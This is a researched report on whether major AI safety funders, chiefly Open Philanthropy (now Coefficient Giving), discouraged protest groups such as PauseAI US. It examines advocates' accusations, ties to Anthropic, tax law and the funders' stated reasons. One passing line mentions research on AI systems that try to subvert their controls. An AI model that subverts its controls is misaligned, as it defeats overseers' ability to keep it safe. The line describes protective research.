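# Whether major funders discourage AI safety advocacy and protest

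## The campaign groups, the funders and what "discourage" could mean

AI safety is work to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, including human extinction. Outside the AI companies, charitable donors fund much of this work, and Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has directed more of their money than any other organisation. Since 2023, campaigners who want to halt the most advanced AI development, especially Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, have complained that Open Philanthropy and funders close to it would not pay for protest or public campaigning. The complaint can mean that funders did not give campaigners money, that they talked other people out of campaigning, or that they did both to protect AI companies. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

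### From an open letter to a protest movement

The campaign groups grew out of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The signatories called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose it if the labs would not act quickly. They did not ask for an end to AI development in general. More than 31,000 people signed, but the labs did not pause.

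Two months later Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht, according to PauseAI's *About Us* page. The group held its first protest on 23 May 2023 outside Microsoft's offices in Brussels. In its announcement, PauseAI (2023) explained that Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and that the protesters wanted governments, especially the European Union, to call a summit on AI risks and pause development until the world was better prepared. A year later PauseAI coordinated protests in thirteen countries. Sharon Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported for Fortune that FLI, which gave the movement its name, had also become PauseAI's largest single funder.

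Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had worked on wild-animal welfare at a think tank, started PauseAI US. She writes in her Future of Life Institute profile, *Holly Elmore*, that after the letter she saw an approach nobody was trying. The group registered as a California nonprofit in January 2024. It is legally separate from the Dutch-based organisation, often called PauseAI Global, so a grant to one does not go to the other. Elmore had to explain this to donors in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*.

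PauseAI Global campaigns to pause frontier AI (the most advanced systems) until developers can prove it safe and the public can control it democratically, and PauseAI US asks for an international treaty to that effect. Besides marching, PauseAI US does grassroots advocacy, in which ordinary people, rather than hired experts, make the case to their representatives. It reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails from supporters.

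Stop AI is a separate group from PauseAI, despite the similar name. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started it in 2024 after a time in PauseAI, because they wanted to break the law in public and PauseAI did not allow it. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that in February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. (Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and that FLI funds its publisher. It is hard to find sources in this field that neither side funds.) PauseAI US says it has not worked with Stop AI since the split.

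Outsiders still confuse the groups, and two incidents have added to the confusion. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its offices over alleged threats by Kirchner, whom Stop AI disowned. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said none of them contained an explicit call to violence. Both groups condemned the attack. A donor who fears being linked to lawbreaking has much more reason to avoid Stop AI than PauseAI, but the donor's critics may not distinguish between them.

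ControlAI, founded in 2023, by contrast holds no demonstrations. It buys advertising, once flying a blimp over an AI summit, and has persuaded British parliamentarians to sign a statement on extinction risk. Transformer describes ControlAI's approach as more of an "inside game", which means seeking influence through access to people in power. Protest is an "outside game" that relies on public pressure.

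### Who decides where the money goes

Open Philanthropy's staff usually find a project, investigate it and recommend a grant, and a donor then decides whether to fund it. The donor is most often Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy worked as the foundation's "outsourced staff", as Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* puts it.

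The adviser and the donor do not always agree. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says its staff sometimes find outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to pursue, and gives some conservative policy groups as an example. So when a campaigner reports that Open Philanthropy said no, the decision may have been made by the adviser or by the couple whose money it is, and outsiders usually cannot tell which.

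The best-known estimate of how much a refusal from Good Ventures matters is in Benjamin Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, from January 2025. Todd, who had just helped to choose grants for another fund, put Good Ventures' share of philanthropic AI safety funding at over 50%. Even among groups that Good Ventures does support, one donor often supplies 80% of the money. Groups in the categories it had dropped could reach perhaps a quarter of the available capital, and in the other fund's latest round they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high. The dropped categories Todd named were many Republican-leaning think tanks, the "rationality" community around the website LessWrong, outreach to high schools, and speculative topics such as the moral status of digital minds. Protest is not on the list, but protest groups could still have been excluded, because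 Todd also left room for any organisation that Open Philanthropy had judged below its bar "for whatever reason".

Coefficient Giving expected to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money into AI grants in 2026, according to its May recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. There is no comparable figure for the share of the field's funding this represents. The share need not have risen with the amount, since the post also mentions dozens of other donors whom Coefficient advises, some with billions to give. In October 2025, Coefficient conceded that it and Good Ventures were a "concentrated share" of the field's funding and that others could correct their blind spots.

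Other funders make their own decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. For each round, it appoints recommenders who choose among the applicants. In the 2024 round, when Todd was a recommender, SFF gave out more than $19 million, against a target of $5–15 million. It also makes small, quick awards outside the main round, which it calls speculation grants. FLI makes grants too, and regranting programmes such as Manifund's give individuals a budget to distribute, mostly in small amounts. A group that Good Ventures will not fund can still get money from these sources, though it must compete for a smaller total.

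### What a donor can support, and what the law allows

Four different activities can be called advocacy or are closely related to it. The first is research, such as Redwood Research's work on keeping AI systems safe even when they try to subvert their controls. The second is policy work with officials, which Coefficient has funded at think tanks like RAND. The third is public communication, including journalism, films and advertising. The fourth is protest and grassroots organising, which is what PauseAI does. If a funder gives generously to the first two and nothing to the fourth, both "they fund advocacy" and "they don't fund advocacy" are only partly true.

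Coefficient's October 2025 appeal to new donors shows the pattern. Its examples of past successes include safety tests, research on AI hardware, think tanks and training courses, but no protest group. These were selected examples rather than a full list of grants, and the appeal also said that growing political interest had produced promising work in advocacy and communications.

The law mostly does not explain the gap. Two kinds of American charity matter here, both named after paragraphs of the tax code. A 501(c)(3), such as PauseAI US, can take tax-deductible gifts but may not make lobbying a substantial part of its work. A 501(c)(4) may lobby as its sole activity, according to the IRS, the federal tax agency, but donors cannot deduct their gifts.

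Tax law defines lobbying narrowly, as the law professor Roger Colinvaux explains in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Know Your Rights* (2025). When a charity addresses the public, it is lobbying only if it takes a view on specific legislation and urges people to act, for instance by calling their senator. A crowd outside OpenAI demanding that the company stop is not lobbying, but an evening spent helping volunteers write to legislators about a particular bill is. Charities are allowed to do some lobbying. If a charity with a $500,000 budget opts into a spending test known as the 501(h) election, it may spend $100,000 a year on lobbying, up to a quarter of it on appeals to the public. The test counts only spending, so unpaid volunteers' hours don't count toward the limit.

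Private foundations work under tighter rules, which are a nuisance but don't ban them from funding groups that lobby. They pay a penalty tax on money they spend on lobbying and on grants they earmark for it. But if a foundation gives a public charity general support and the charity later spends some of it on lobbying, the foundation generally owes no tax, according to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*. A foundation may also fund a 501(c)(4) if it takes on "expenditure responsibility", which in practice is a duty to monitor how the recipient uses the money, according to the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*. Grants to a Dutch foundation such as PauseAI Global would probably require similar paperwork.

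According to Adler & Colvin's *Nonprofits and ICE* (2025), a law firm's guide for nonprofits, charities may organise lawful demonstrations and private foundations may fund them. An organiser will probably keep its tax exemption if a few people trespass at a peaceful, permitted rally, but may lose it if it plans an occupation of the building. The IRS once refused exemption to a group that mainly sponsored anti-war demonstrations and urged people there to commit civil disobedience. A funder is rarely responsible for what a grantee does unless it earmarked money for the illegal act or helped decide on it. The law therefore gives a donor some reason to avoid Stop AI but hardly any to avoid PauseAI US.

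Funders may still be uneasy about supporting protest even when it is legal. In *My Grandfather Showed Me Why Protest Is Essential*, published in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, a staff member of the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, a watchdog group, writes that many progressive funders have been withdrawing from groups involved in protest out of fear and misinformation about the rules. Senator Ted Cruz has also introduced a bill that could expose organisations to criminal charges if they fund or coordinate protests that turn violent. None of this concerns AI, and it came well after the complaints of 2023 began, so it cannot explain them, though it could explain some caution since.

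### Three accusations in one word

The easiest accusation to check is that funders refused to give money, but a group's absence from a public list of grants doesn't prove it, because the group may never have applied. In the discussion under Coefficient's May 2026 post, one of its grantmakers listed reasons why groups it rates well may still be underfunded. The group may want a wider mix of donors, the extra money might do some good but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard for funding, or no one may have had time to review the request. Proving a refusal requires an application, a date and an answer. A refusal supports the general complaint only if the funder rejected protest as a category, rather than one group for, say, weak management or a thin record. The way to find out is to check whether the same funder gave money to any group doing that kind of work.

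Refusing to fund a group is different from discouraging it, since a funder can refuse a grant and still wish the applicant well. To show that a funder discouraged anyone, a critic needs evidence of an act, such as a warning to another donor, a condition on a grant, or a hint to a grantee that marching would count against it. Emails showing such an act would be enough, as would testimony from a named person who changed plans because of it. Channels for this do exist. Coefficient's partnerships team advises over 20 individual donors to AI safety, and a private warning through that team could lose a campaign group far more money than a single refused grant.

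Discouragement is hardest to judge when nobody says anything. If a single foundation supplies 80% of an organisation's budget, staff may drop the idea of a rally because they guess that the foundation would dislike it. The campaigner loses an ally, just as if the foundation had objected. But the cause is then the concentration of money and what people believe about the donor, who may not have applied any pressure. Whether to call this "discouraging" is partly a matter of taste, though it would be fair to ask whether the funder knew about the effect and did anything to correct it. Coefficient's public invitation to other donors to "make new bets" counts a little in its favour, though it didn't mention protest.

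The accusation that funders did these things to protect AI companies needs the most evidence. Owning shares in a company, or having friends or a spouse who work there, gives a funder a reason to go easy on it but doesn't show that the funder acted on that reason. A funder who sincerely thinks protest backfires would turn down the same applications. Internal records of a decision could distinguish the two motives, and without those records, the pattern of grants might. A funder trying to shield companies should also avoid supporting outside audits, critical reporting and strict regulation, while one who only doubts protest should be willing to support them. Coefficient's May 2026 post calls for new projects that would publicly score AI companies and audit them from outside, which fits poorly with a wish to shield them. But a poor score would harm a company much less than a moratorium, so a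 better test is how a funder treats people who argue for a binding halt but don't take part in protests.

Open Philanthropy was the earliest major funder of the American campaign to build more housing. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its chief executive recalls backing that movement when it had almost no organisers. The organisation clearly does not object to organisers as such. If it treated AI differently, that could be because it thought the politics of AI more delicate, or because it had ties to the AI industry and almost none to opponents of new housing. The housing grants fit both explanations equally well, so they do not show which is right.

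## The advocates' case that funders avoided protest

Elmore first argued her case in July 2023, before PauseAI US existed. She had asked for money on Manifund to campaign for a moratorium on advanced AI. When she began to worry that Manifund could not pay for political advocacy, she added a defence of the idea. She wrote that she had quit her job to do this because people in AI safety were biased against political advocacy, policy specialists as much as technical researchers.

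Elmore's model was the animal movement. The Humane League persuades companies to adopt reforms such as larger cages for farmed animals. In her view, it succeeds partly because PETA and Direct Action Everywhere publicly demand much more. Their demands shift the Overton window, the range of policies people consider acceptable to discuss, and larger cages seem modest by comparison. AI safety groups were trying to gain influence from the inside without that outside pressure, so she thought they were often at the mercy of industry.

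Several people had told her they were afraid to do things that AI companies disliked. They worried that the companies would stop cooperating with their own organisation, or with the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested new models for dangerous abilities. Elmore asked how good such tests could be if the testers had to avoid annoying the companies. Public pressure would give testers and regulators something to bargain with. She thought the FLI letter had shown that the public would listen, yet effective altruists were still telling her it was "unrealistic". (Effective altruism, or EA, is a philanthropic movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Open Philanthropy is one of its largest funders.)

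Elmore called inside-game strategies and relationships "worth maintaining" and offered to do the neglected work herself, since she had no attachments in the field to protect. The people in her account were afraid of AI companies, and she did not mention Open Philanthropy.

### The accusation against Open Philanthropy

Elmore blamed Open Philanthropy by name in a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in the winter of 2025–26, after the Forum's annual donation vote. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quoted the post in March 2026. Elmore wrote that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring a pause, either as a policy or as an advocacy cause. She said she now knew it had done so "because they serve Anthropic's interests". According to her, its people lied to her and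 tried to make her feel stupid so that she would drop the idea, and many effective altruists then took their cue from them.

Elmore's account is weaker than it first appears as evidence that Open Philanthropy refused her money, because she describes a conversation about strategy and mentions no application or sum. It is much more serious as an accusation of discouragement. If staff at the field's largest funder tried to shame her out of organising, they plainly discouraged her, even though she went ahead.

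Elmore also denied that PauseAI US was struggling for money. When a reader suggested that its fundraising difficulties showed a lack of enthusiasm among major funders, she replied that it had many funders, including FLI and SFF. Her remaining complaint was about Open Philanthropy, which she said had given her "the runaround". She thought her group's finances were healthier than those of most EA charities because it did not depend on one or two sources. It expected to spend about $440,000 that year and hoped to raise $1 million in 2026. She had been more worried in November 2024, when the group had money only until the end of the year.

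No document or second witness has publicly confirmed Elmore's account of 2023. She did not say in the post what the nonsensical reasons were, who gave them, or how she later learned the true one. Transformer reported the accusation as hers and added no evidence for it. The 2023 defence on Manifund supports her account a little, since it shows that she was meeting resistance at the time and hearing about people's fear of AI companies. But those people feared losing access to the companies' models, which is different from a funder acting on Anthropic's behalf. Her word is reasonable evidence that someone at Open Philanthropy turned the idea down and that she found the explanation poor, but it is weak evidence about that person's motives.

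### Other complaints, with other explanations

Other advocates have complained about the same shortage of money, mostly without accusing anyone of working for Anthropic. Greg Colbourn gave one bitcoin, then worth about $90,000, in response to a November appeal from PauseAI US (2024). He was disappointed that all the big AI safety funders were still "overwhelmingly focused" on making AI systems safe or controllable. He thought this research had made too little progress to save anyone in time, so a global moratorium was nearly the only hope. A funder who expects the research to work would spend money differently from Colbourn, even without a hidden motive.

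Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), had a more detailed theory. CAIP lobbied in Washington for ambitious AI legislation and closed in 2025, partly because of its own hiring mistakes. In a series of essays that year, he estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and argued that the ratio should be reversed. He listed eleven policies that academics had proposed, some of them years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail or taken to the people who could enact them.

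To explain the imbalance, Green-Lowe looked up the careers of the grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, SFF and three other funders. He found one person with definite experience of political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little experience. He counted each borderline case as half an advocate and each person with a little experience as 15% of one, for a total of about five advocates, compared with about nineteen researchers. He concluded that grantmakers fund research because it is the work they understand. He described the people he had dealt with as thoughtful and well-intentioned.

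Green-Lowe's weights are debatable, but even if all five borderline people count as full advocates, researchers still outnumber advocates by more than two to one. It is harder to tell whether this imbalance caused the funders' preference for research, because a funder that had already decided research was the better investment would naturally hire researchers to choose which projects to support. Green-Lowe, who was writing about funders that had turned him down, thought he had ruled out every good reason for that preference earlier in the series. That is a lot to claim about a strategic question with so little evidence on either side.

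The refusal to fund CAIP is better documented than Elmore's. Open Philanthropy decided not to fund CAIP shortly before it hired a governance expert in April 2025. Green-Lowe said the funders told him only that they had concluded CAIP was less valuable than their other options. CAIP employed professionals with years of experience on Capitol Hill and held no marches, so a dislike of protest can't explain the decision. Either a wish to spare AI companies from strict laws or a low opinion of CAIP would explain it, but outsiders can't tell which because the funders gave no detailed reasons.

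PauseAI Global's own appeal from mid-2026, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by da Rui and Fournes, develops the argument about outside pressure. In their hypothetical example, a policy expert from ControlAI briefs a member of the European Parliament, who is persuaded but does nothing because acting would use up political capital and no voter has written to her about the issue. A second briefing would not change this, but six months of letters from constituents might. They say they saw this problem at their conference in Brussels, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support.

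On this view, lobbyists and organisers depend on each other. Da Rui and Fournes draw on Bill Moyer, a social movement strategist, who thought that a lasting movement needs ordinary citizens who care, reformers inside institutions, rebels who force the issue onto the agenda, and "change agents" who organise the citizens. A movement missing any of these tends to stall. Da Rui and Fournes place ControlAI among the reformers and PauseAI among the change agents, and they present PauseAI's protests as a way to show politicians how many people care.

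PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years, across more than fifteen countries, and da Rui and Fournes treat that figure as a measure of how neglected the work is. In November 2025, Redwood Research received a single research grant of $36 million from Coefficient, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. That grant was worth more than sixty times what PauseAI had spent since it began. The gap shows where the field's money goes, but it doesn't show that anyone rejected PauseAI unfairly, and da Rui and Fournes don't claim that. They think the sceptics have misjudged how much public opinion can achieve and how quickly a movement can grow.

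Lack of awareness may also contribute to the funding gap. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026), Vael Gates, who founded the grassroots group Humans in Control, writes that grassroots groups have been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety, and that this is not common knowledge. The shortage affects both 501(c)(3) charities and 501(c)(4) groups. Gates adds that a group short of money learns to think small, and may then fail to act when it has the chance. If so, underfunding could leave groups with the weak track records that later deter funders. Elmore has similarly complained that effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then cited the small crowds as a reason to dismiss her.

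All these witnesses have a stake, since they run such groups, used to run them or donate to them. But they agree about the shortage even though they disagree about its cause, which makes the shortage easier to believe.

### The ties to Anthropic

Elmore's explanation depends on the close and mostly public connections between funders and Anthropic. According to Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn led its $124 million Series A, an early funding round, in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, its chief executive. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policy. He has said publicly that his wife owns significant equity in Anthropic and some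 in OpenAI, and he has declined to claim that this doesn't affect his views.

When Elmore spoke to Open Philanthropy in 2023, Moskovitz, the donor behind most of its grants, had invested in a company that a pause would directly hurt. Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, was married to that company's president. Most people would call that a serious conflict of interest, but no public evidence shows that either man had any part in what she was told.

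Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, has rules for such cases. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and relevant financial interests, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team can then require disclosure to the people approving the grant, review by an independent person, or full recusal. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The rules are easiest to apply when a grantmaker's friend runs the charity asking for money. A request from PauseAI US raises a less familiar problem, because the grant might hurt a company that the grantmaker's friends or family own shares in. The policy's definition of a conflict is broad enough to cover that, but someone would have to recognize that it applies. The published summary sets no duties for the donors who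 have the final say.

Moskovitz may have since reduced his own conflict of interest. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a compiled reference page and a weak source, says he and Cari Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. If that is right, they can no longer get richer from those shares, though the nonprofit would still have more to give away if Anthropic prospered. It is unclear how much else they or Tallinn own. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are "pretty leveraged" into AI.

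Coefficient also has a newer reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Transformer valued those pledges at about $38 billion in March 2026, before the company went public. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told him, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". An adviser hoping to win these donors would have an obvious reason not to fund protests outside their offices, and PauseAI US has held protests at Anthropic's. But this incentive grew with Anthropic's value, so it can explain caution in 2026 much better than it can explain a conversation in 2023.

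Transformer quotes Karnofsky arguing for approaches that help companies do more "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". Someone who believes that will see little use in a campaign to stop the companies altogether. His critics call this motivated reasoning, and perhaps it is, but he could hold the view sincerely even though he is married to someone who profits from it. Even he might not know how much the marriage influenced him.

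The same connections have also led to the opposite accusation. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, the Washington Examiner's Crozier (2026) complained that Anthropic's friends were paying for public warnings about AI, whereas Elmore thinks money close to Anthropic suppresses such warnings. Both could be partly right if Anthropic's allies like warnings that lead to moderate regulation and dislike calls for a halt. But a theory that can account for both promoting and suppressing warnings explains little without evidence of actual decisions.

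SFF does not fit Elmore's theory well. Its main donor, Tallinn, has invested in Anthropic, yet SFF has given grants to PauseAI US. Such an investment is therefore not enough by itself to keep a funder away from protest.

The example is better evidence of the opinions of Tallinn's recommenders than of his own, because he generally does not vote on SFF's grants. In the 2024 discussion of PauseAI US's appeal, one participant said that he leaves the choice to others because of his investments, and another replied that his reasons were mostly unrelated to them. Still, Tallinn set up a system in which his money could go to people trying to halt Anthropic, a company he had backed, and he allowed those grants, which an investor bent on protecting the company would have been unlikely to do.

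The first participant replied that the recommenders might be more biased towards industry than they realised. That could be true of some of them, but it is hard to test, because anyone who believes it can treat a refusal as proof and dismiss a grant as an exception. SFF's behaviour shows that the financial tie alone is not enough to explain a refusal, but it does not clear Open Philanthropy, which has different staff and a different donor.

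### Whether others took their cue

FLI and SFF did not follow Open Philanthropy's lead, since both fund PauseAI US. It is less clear whether the wider effective altruism community did, but votes on the Forum provide some evidence. In the 2024 round of its readers' annual vote on how to divide a pot of donations, PauseAI US did very well but narrowly missed a share of the money. Some donors who had read the discussion gave to it separately. A reader who replied to a later post by Elmore checked the votes on her earlier posts and found that most of her writing on AI had a clearly positive score. Her comments attacking effective altruists for being too close to AI companies had scores of 51 and 39. Even a post telling readers that many of them were selling out ended slightly above zero after 60 votes.

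Elmore answered that the Forum is full of younger and less involved people, who like the idea of a pause about as much as the general public does. She said the opposition came from the core community in the San Francisco Bay Area, where people work directly in AI safety. That is a fair objection to using the vote as a test, because people who control budgets or depend on grants are a small minority of voters. Her answer also makes her claim much narrower, since it now concerns that core community rather than "many of you".

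The replies suggest other reasons people kept their distance. Several readers who were open to a pause objected to her telling a whole community that it was wrong. She accused one critic of threatening to withdraw his concern about AI because she had made him uncomfortable, but he had worked with a member of her staff on a project arguing for grassroots outreach to Congress. One of her supporters attributed the community's reluctance to the appeal of well-paid jobs at Anthropic, which would make the company, rather than the funders, the source of the pressure. Nobody in the thread described dropping a plan to protest because of Open Philanthropy.

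There is better evidence that refusals lead to more refusals without anyone encouraging them. A reader commenting on PauseAI US's 2024 appeal asked Elmore what SFF and other funders had told her. The reader reasoned that one funder's refusal might be a sign that others should refuse too, but warned that relying too heavily on a few grantmakers' opinions could cause the community to miss good projects. Someone asked Green-Lowe why the major donors had passed on CAIP if its policies were reasonable and its team was strong. He could not say, because they had not told him. A small donor who doesn't know the reasons has to guess, and may well guess that the professionals know something bad about the group. A large funder can therefore put others off without warning them or wanting them to follow, most easily when it doesn't explain its refusal.

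## The funders' reasons for caution

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have publicly explained any decision about PauseAI or PauseAI US. It has described in general terms how it chooses AI grants, and a few of its staff have given personal opinions on public campaigning. Most of the more specific reasons in circulation come from other people. Elmore once complained on the Forum about people "denying my grant applications" because protests "aren't to their tastes", but she did not name the funder or quote its answer.

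Trevor Levin, of Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, came closest to giving an answer. In December 2023 a commenter, Akash, told him that Open Philanthropy was too wary of advocacy and lobbying, and had probably helped push the field towards research. Levin replied in *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act* (posting as tlevin, 2023) that its strategy was "pretty bullish" on communications and advocacy, but that it had needed time to hire people who understood the opportunities. Akash then asked what he thought of several campaigners, including Elmore and PauseAI.

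Levin replied in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act*, with an "extra-heavy" warning that he was speaking for himself. He liked some advocacy that he thought Open Philanthropy shouldn't fund, because a grant had to clear a higher bar and Open Philanthropy was not always the right funder. He was "not sure what to think" about Elmore and PauseAI. He approved of making the public aware of catastrophic risks, and of a protest where they handed Meta employees a research paper. The demand for a pause bothered him more because, although the public seemed to like it, it might backfire with the experts policymakers consult. He also thought these activists sometimes overstated or simplified their claims.

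This is lukewarm, but it isn't hostile to protest. Levin said he would be excited to see people with a strong record in animal campaigns try similar techniques on AI policy, which is close to what Elmore had proposed that July. But he also praised CAIP, the lobbying group that Open Philanthropy declined to fund in 2025, so praise from one staff member did not guarantee funding. He had also only recently joined the staff, so his comments are weak evidence of what somebody else told Elmore earlier in 2023.

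### Muehlhauser's two statements

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Levin's team, gave a fuller account of Open Philanthropy's thinking in *lukeprog's Quick takes* on 14 November 2024 (lukeprog, 2024). He said he kept encountering misconceptions about what it funded and why. Open Philanthropy declined the vast majority of the opportunities it came across, he wrote, and most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. He said his colleagues often thought the work was good, but they had other priorities that quarter or another funder was a better fit.

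One of his examples was that some organisations may prefer funders without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies. He did not mention PauseAI US, but a group that protests outside Anthropic would be an obvious candidate. This explains a gap in funding only if the group itself does not want Open Philanthropy's money, and Elmore's complaint is that Open Philanthropy turned her away.

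According to Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy did not know how large the risk from AI was, which dangers were most worrying, when they might arrive or what would reduce them. He said it had therefore put most of its AI money into training people and producing basic knowledge, rather than "work that advocates for specific interventions". PauseAI exists to demand one specific intervention, so this explanation is the closest Open Philanthropy has come to an official reason for not funding it.

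Da Rui and Fournes have a reply, though they do not address Muehlhauser by name. They see the demand for a pause as a way to build a body of voters who care about catastrophic risk and would help any serious safety policy pass. They say the movement has a single demand because nobody can rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". That seems true of movements, but a funder could accept it and still doubt that people recruited to demand a pause would turn out to support a milder policy.

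Muehlhauser was describing where most of the money went, and he did not say that advocacy was excluded. He wrote that grantees argued for different and sometimes opposite policies, including some that nearly all the leading AI companies seemed to oppose. He called those companies' safety precautions inadequate and thought his grantees criticised them too rarely. But one donor on the Forum had formed the impression that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund any organisation that worked against AI companies.

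When readers doubted that such criticism was common, Muehlhauser posted about thirty links in January 2025. Most led to posts by individuals on X, and he later withdrew two because Open Philanthropy had never funded the journalists. The list is decent evidence that people funded by Open Philanthropy felt free to criticise AI companies in public, but much weaker evidence that it would pay an organisation to do so full time.

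In a second, personal statement on 3 December 2024, Muehlhauser wrote that since 2010 he had thought everyone would probably die or lose nearly all power over the future if anyone built superintelligence under anything like current conditions. He was less sure once he took other people's opinions into account. He wrote that people who were certain of disaster should be encouraged to say so "loudly and repeatedly", because the greatest barrier to useful action was a lack of political will.

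PauseAI might make a similar argument, but he went on to say that public argument, though it might be necessary, was "far from sufficient". He argued that it could achieve only so much while the evidence was unclear, AI had automated little of the economy and its failures had killed few people. Most concrete progress, he said, had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples were the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act, the companies' own safety policies and export controls on chips, among others.

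Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, replied the same day that this quiet work might have done more harm than good. He thought the export controls were feeding an arms race with China and the companies' safety policies had delayed real regulation. He also thought that people who worked privately often could not state their true motives, which made their policies worse. He stressed that he was not confident about any of this. But if he is even partly right, the inside game's record is a weaker reason to prefer it than Muehlhauser supposed.

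The two men agreed that political will was the bottleneck. A funder who believes that has a reason to pay for things that create political will, which could include protest as well as books, films and journalism. In his note, Muehlhauser endorses loud argument but doesn't mention marches. His case for the limits of public argument rested partly on how little AI had done by 2024, and that part weakens as AI does more.

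### Whose reputation was at stake

Habryka had already offered a different explanation of Open Philanthropy's choices in his reply to the November statement. He argued that applicants' prospects depended on what Good Ventures would pay for, since by his estimate it provided at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. He said staff had to stay "in-sync" with their main donor, so he expected their estimates of a project's value to be least reliable where Good Ventures had strong opinions connected with its reputation. He also guessed that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz could cost a group a grant.

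Habryka went further in a podcast the following spring. His main claim, according to *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025), was that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation sometime between mid-2023 and early 2024, and that this tightly constrained Open Philanthropy. A project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, not just safe. Street protest would be among the first things excluded under such a rule, because nobody can promise a donor that every marcher will behave or that every placard will look sensible in a newspaper.

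Muehlhauser answered the written version on 19 November. He agreed that a lot had changed over the past year but rejected the 95% figure, particularly for his own team. He said staff often disagreed about which grants to recommend and had never decided by majority vote. He also said other donors had millions available for the right-of-centre AI advocacy that Good Ventures would not fund. He was replying to "just a few points" and did not address the one about reputation.

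Habryka then offered to bet that Good Ventures had supplied over 90% of the money in question in 2024. He had less insight into AI governance and policy, the team a protest group would most naturally apply to, and conceded that the share could be substantially lower there. He also had a grievance, because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding most of Lightcone's work outside LessWrong. He knew Open Philanthropy's staff well, but he was guessing about Moskovitz's motives.

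In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a few areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and by default would not enter new ones. Moskovitz explained his reasons in the Forum debate that followed, where he said "PR risk" was too narrow a description of the problem. He said grants also caused him stress and used up his energy, attention and political influence, and he had less of these than of money. He had cut areas where his conviction was low and the potential for pain was high. An Open Philanthropy executive added that staff would now need a stronger case to recommend anything that required the donors' limited attention.

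That announcement did not mention protest, but a small, controversial group asking for a kind of grant the donor had not made before would do badly on all those counts. This could explain the donor's caution without a wish to protect Anthropic, which is Elmore's explanation. The dates only partly fit, though. The withdrawal came a year after her conversation with Open Philanthropy, and only the earliest part of the period Habryka gave for Moskovitz's change of mind overlaps with that conversation. By October 2025 Good Ventures had relaxed some of the restrictions, including those on research into digital minds and on right-of-centre AI policy, again with no mention of protest.

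### Objections to paying for protest

No funder has publicly cited any of the objections below as its reason for refusing to fund PauseAI. The objections come from Levin, from other people in AI safety, and from da Rui and Fournes, who raised several to answer them.

Levin worried about polarisation. He wanted AI safety to stay somewhat bipartisan and thought advocates should avoid making enemies where they could, especially among mainstream AI researchers and people working on fairness and bias. PauseAI tries to address this concern by staying nonpartisan and choosing language that works across the political mainstream. Its conference at the European Parliament in February 2026 had panellists from four political families. Quiet policy work by insiders can polarise an issue too. Habryka thought one product of such work, President Biden's executive order on AI, had been a major driver of polarisation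 because it lumped extinction together with more partisan concerns.

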